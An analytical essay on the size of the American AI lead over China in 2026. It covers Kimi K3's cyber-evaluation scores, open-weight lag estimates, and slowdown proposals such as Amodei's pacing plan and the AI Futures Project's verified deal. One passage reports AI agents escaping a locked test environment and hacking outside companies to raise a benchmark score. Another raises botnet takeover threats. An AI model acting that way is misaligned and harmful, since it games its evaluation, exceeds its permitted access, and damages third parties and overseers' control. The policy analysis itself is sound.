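A week after K3's launch, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published the results of their joint testing of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the best American models on two tests.

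ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. In the final and most serious stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

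| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the final stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models already on the market had done so in six and seven. The simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But K3's single success means someone with the weights could use it to attack a small, poorly protected company after gaining initial access. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting any of this.

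These are gaps in test scores, which the two institutes did not convert into months. They also called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, and their rating of K3's overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. Early private tests gave mixed results. Mowshowitz cites one in which K3 matched GPT-5.5 in security work, and a security researcher who found that K3 did worse on most of his tests than Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceX's AI division.

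### Four to seven months

Shortly before, UK AISI had estimated the gap in months, though its estimate did not include K3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models and concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. UK AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

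The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and in the network attack it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best hacking models when new. The range of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model of the time, and other Chinese models were further behind.

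Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the longer lag on network attacks is part of a wider pattern in which open-weight models can look very strong but cope less well with unfamiliar problems (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). He suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its other abilities. The British results fit his view, but UK AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. The institute also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

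With the usual two-month reserve, a lag of four to seven months allows a delay of two to five months. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would leave the leader anywhere from two months behind to one month ahead. This estimate of the lag may be slightly too long, since UK AISI did not adapt its setup to get the most out of the open models. The lag could also grow, because in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded, and it did not claim that open models would match these jumps as quickly as earlier ones.

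UK AISI instead treats the months of lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards. If the lag had fallen to weeks in hacking too, most organizations would not have had time to repair their systems.

### How both sides could be right

The analysts who put the gap at weeks and those who put it at months were mostly looking at different tasks. An Arena voter picks the better of two web pages, which rewards good design and code that works at first sight. Votes can't measure abilities that voters can't check. By contrast, an exploit either takes over the browser or fails, and a hard mathematics problem has a definite answer. K3 could therefore be level with the American frontier in front-end programming while being more than seven months behind on FrontierMath and a long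 way behind in hacking.

Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also favored K3's strengths. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested hacking, biology or how well the model handles very long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. Moonshot also ran K3 at its maximum effort setting, which lets a model use more tokens and usually raises its scores. The Decoder suggests that distillation made the results more uneven, because Anthropic's filters block the hacking answers that a company would need to copy that skill.

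The two sides also compared K3 with different versions of the American models. Customers use Fable 5 and Sol with safeguards that block many security questions. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks publicized a case in which K3 did a defensive security task that both American models had refused. K3 was the better model for that customer. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American safeguards, so they measured the capabilities of the underlying models rather than those of the versions on sale.

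American companies also had models that the public comparisons left out. Axios noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In scaling01's view, K3 had caught up with one generation of American models while the laboratories had moved on to the next, and legal uncertainty was keeping the newest models off the market. This is partly speculation, since outsiders could not test those models. Moonshot may also have had unreleased models, but it released K3 before it could serve it reliably, and some customers could not get a response.

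scaling01 also projected when China would catch up with the part of the frontier that outsiders could estimate. On the Chinese trend, a model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. At Moonshot's faster recent pace, that would happen in late December 2026. The forward-looking lag is therefore five to eight months from K3's release. A government deciding in July whether to pause should also have given more weight to the hacking results than to the Arena vote on web design, because the purpose of a pause is to stay ahead in dangerous abilities.

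### After the summer

By autumn, the estimate of five to seven weeks was out of date even on the Artificial Analysis index, which had produced it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, Opus 4.8 was 5.4 months old and Fable 5 was 5.0 months old. If no Chinese model had improved on K3 by then, the lag on that index had grown to about five months, which would allow a delay of about three months. On the Epoch index, the same assumption gives the 8.2 to 9.1 months calculated earlier.

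Both figures are upper limits, because Chinese companies had released newer models. Moonshot had given K3 further post-training to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams, found that K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 with the same number of parameters. An October version of V4.1 Flash beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 with about half as many parameters. These results show that Chinese developers were still improving their models between major releases. However, a score on Japanese financial exams is weak evidence of ability in hacking or mathematics, and neither comparison measures how far Chinese models were behind American ones.

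Neither of the other figures published that autumn is a measured lag for K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.4. The 3% in China Daily is a difference in scores, and the nine months in Ahmed's article is a forecast. A planner in early December therefore had to work from the range between K3's lag at its release and the November upper limit. On the Epoch index, that range is 4.4 to 9.1 months, which allows a delay of 2.4 to 7.1 months.

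## Spending the lead on a slowdown in late 2026

Strategists had written about using part of the American lead for safety before the AI companies took up the idea in mid-2026. In July the companies' employees asked for a way to slow down, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division called for slower development. In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run.

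### The July petition

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of American AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

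A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents did this to get a better score on a hacking test. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

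Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. According to a count quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers made up almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX was conspicuously missing. Mowshowitz supported the petition but did not expect that developers would often be willing to "burn the lead" completely.

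### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He thought a similar group of agents might be able, within six to 12 months, to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

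He had seen little point in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, which is why he now thinks an extra year or two would reduce the risk so much.

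His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices while it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and verify that they complied. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

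An agreement with China would make the length of the American lead less important, since China would be slowing down too.

### Six weeks out of six to 12 months

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but again argued for slowing it. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

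If every leading American company had stopped making progress for those six weeks, or about 1.4 months, the cost would have been

1.4 ÷ 12 ≈ 12% of a 12-month lead

1.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 23% of a six-month lead

That is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead. Amodei says the lead is rarely longer than this, so the share would usually be at least as large. Using the Epoch index's range of 4.4 to 9.1 months, the share would be 15 to 31%.

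Nine to 17 delays of this size would add up to the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. If two months are kept in reserve, a lead of six to 12 months allows three to seven such delays. With the same reserve, even Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would not cover two full years.

Amodei nevertheless wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That would be true only if China slowed down too, whether because it had agreed to, had less to copy or was held back by the United States. He wants to keep the export controls. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also supports three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

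The table shows how much of China's normal progress the United States would have to prevent to gain one or two years and still be two months ahead at the end.

| American lead | Extra time wanted | If the US stops completely | If the US continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 67% | 33% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 83% | 42% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 17% | 8% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 58% | 29% |

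In the last row, China can gain at most ten months on the United States. If the United States stops for two years, China can make at most ten months' progress in that time, so it has to move 58% slower than normal. If the United States continues at half speed, it takes four years to fall two years behind its original schedule. It makes two years' progress in that time, so China can make up to 34 months' progress in 48 months and has to move only 29% slower than normal.

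A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes therefore needs much weaker restrictions on China than a complete stop would, but they have to last twice as long. Moonshot expects that losing its overseas computing power would at least double the time between its major releases, which suggests that a cut of a third is possible. But that is one company's forecast, and another Chinese developer could overtake Moonshot.

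### Why one company cannot spend a national lead

A company acting alone can slow the American frontier only for as long as it is ahead of its American competitors. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week halt would hold back the frontier for six weeks. If it were one month ahead, OpenAI would overtake it after a month and advance the frontier from then on. If the two were level, the halt would have no effect on the frontier.

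The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart in 2025. On that estimate, the leader could use at most two months of a national lead of six to 12 months before another American company caught up.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explained why a company that fears disaster might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads the race, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. It would then expect stopping to make the world less safe. But each company can believe it is the careful one, and then none of them stops. A law that applied to all of them would remove this reason to continue.

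No such law was close in the autumn of 2026. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) said the companies would first have to agree on whether a slowdown limits a model's capabilities, the compute spent on research or something else, and on who checks compliance. Leicht added that President Trump had shown no interest and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Some people also argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

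Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators could check, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down too would have to trust their findings.

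### From six weeks to three days

Subtracting six weeks from the lead for a six-week delay assumes that the delay sets progress back by six weeks. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is a setback of two to three days, which would be only about 1% of a lead of six to 12 months.

Lifland attributes the small effect to Anthropic's research continuing during the delay. The company's staff and existing models can keep looking for better training methods while the run waits, so a run that starts in January can use methods that were not ready in November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It covers only the delay to pretraining, not the transfer of staff to alignment work.

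The delay could still be worthwhile. Anthropic wanted time to improve its next model's security and alignment, and it can do six weeks of that work even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Better security would also protect the lead from theft.

Lifland's group expects more from another of Anthropic's commitments. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Because the wait applies to each new model, it repeatedly interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research, while postponing one training run interrupts it only once.

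The next table gives the group's median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

These estimates are very uncertain. The one for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

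The United States could probably adopt the longer wait alone without losing its lead, at least for a while. A two-month delay is shorter than the 2.4 to 7.1 months that the Epoch range allows, but a delay of 3.5 to 5 months fits only if the lead is nearer the top of that range. Lifland supports the proposal and would make the wait longer, which would soon use up the remaining margin.

### Many years and a deal with China

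Lifland and Amodei largely agree about the size of the lead but disagree about how much time alignment needs. Lifland's group doubts that researchers, even with help from AI systems, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. It therefore wants a slowdown of many years, and because the American lead is "nowhere near that long", it concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

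Neither side derives its figure from a list of research tasks, so it is hard to say which is closer to correct. Their standards also differ, since Amodei's year or two is meant to reduce the risk greatly and Lifland's many years are meant to make it very small. But Amodei's figure is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan also depends on slowing China. Lifland's longer figure makes this much harder to do through restrictions alone. For example, stopping for ten years and still finishing two months ahead would require preventing 92 to 97% of Chinese progress.

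Waiting alone would also gain the world no more time than the length of the lead, however long American companies held back. If American companies could build Amodei's internet-hijacking agents six to 12 months after September 2026, and Chinese companies are six to 12 months behind, Chinese companies could build them 12 to 24 months after September 2026. Holding Chinese companies back or giving them less to copy could delay them further, and an agreement could delay both countries' companies.

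The AI Futures Project had published its preferred agreement in July in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This ten-year delay is ten to 20 times as long as Amodei's lead. The group recommends this scenario, Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would advance slowly under supervision.

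A summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, explains how the deal would work. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. A secret project running on smuggled chips would be too small to keep up.

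To prevent the breakout that Aschenbrenner feared, Plan A proposes making new computing power easy to destroy. Each country could hold a switch that disables chips the other has installed since the deal. They could also build new data centers in third countries, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If the deal collapsed, neither country would keep the computing power it had gained during the deal.

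Leicht and Singer are less confident about verification. Singer calls the science "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. It may well be feasible to count the chips in a declared building but not to prove what they are computing, and a slowdown that allows some training needs both.

### Pausing first and negotiating later

Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government looked for ways to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

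It resembles Greenblatt's plan with the same letter. That plan needs one to three years, and by Epoch's figures the American lead alone could provide at most about seven months.

Talks would also use up the lead that Plan B relies on. If the United States paused for four months of unsuccessful negotiation while China continued at full speed, a lead of 4.4 to 9.1 months would shrink to between 0.4 and 5.1 months. At the low end, the United States would have to race immediately. China could gain by prolonging the talks, unless it had to slow down while they lasted. An American government following this plan would therefore need a deadline, or an early Chinese concession that it could verify.

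### Bessent's objection

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in AI talks with China, rejected a pause on September 8: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he also said at the event that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a week later that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

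Beijing's first reaction supported Bessent's premise. According to Leicht and Singer, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw both Amodei's call and the opposition to a moratorium as ways of containing China.

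But a rival's refusal to pause rules out only a pause longer than the slack. Bessent's argument is much stronger against the year or two that Amodei wants, and stronger still against ten years. It is also not a reason to refuse a pause that China joins. The Center for American Progress points out that his objection assumed China would refuse, so he might change his mind if China cooperated, though it concedes that he might not.

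In June Bessent had described another use for the lead. He said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If he is right, each month of a pause before the talks would weaken the American position. Lifland, by contrast, expects China to take the talks more seriously if the United States has already stopped. Neither offers evidence about how Chinese leaders would react.

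### What China would get from a deal

The Center for American Progress argues that China has its own reasons to talk. An out-of-control AI system could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American company under pressure to release its next model. Singer expects China's position to change if its companies begin to see dangerous behavior in their own models. With a six- to 12-month lag, they would usually see it later than American companies. The Center therefore suggests briefing Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack. It also wants both countries to publish their alignment and control research, and thinks the United States might benefit from publishing some of its own even if China does not.

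An agreement would still have to settle whether the United States stays ahead. If both countries halved their speed, China's lag would double from 6–12 months to 12–24 months, because China would take twice as long to cover the same distance. If they instead agreed on a maximum level of capability, China could catch up while the United States waited. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, so he would presumably prefer an equal slowdown, which China has the most reason to refuse.

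Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published by the legal site Lawfare, expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Access to American chips is an obvious source of leverage, and the United States would lose little by making the threat if China believed it. But the November rule on renting chips abroad has already restricted some of that access, so there is less left to threaten to cut off. The United States could instead offer chips as a reward, but on the Institute for Progress's production figures, selling two million H200s could erase the whole lead, so it would need to be sure that China had slowed down before delivering them.

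The two governments settled for much less in 2026. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst dangers possible. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) called the meeting a possible "fatal blunder". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the next meeting, in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither the channel nor the exchange requires any company to slow down.
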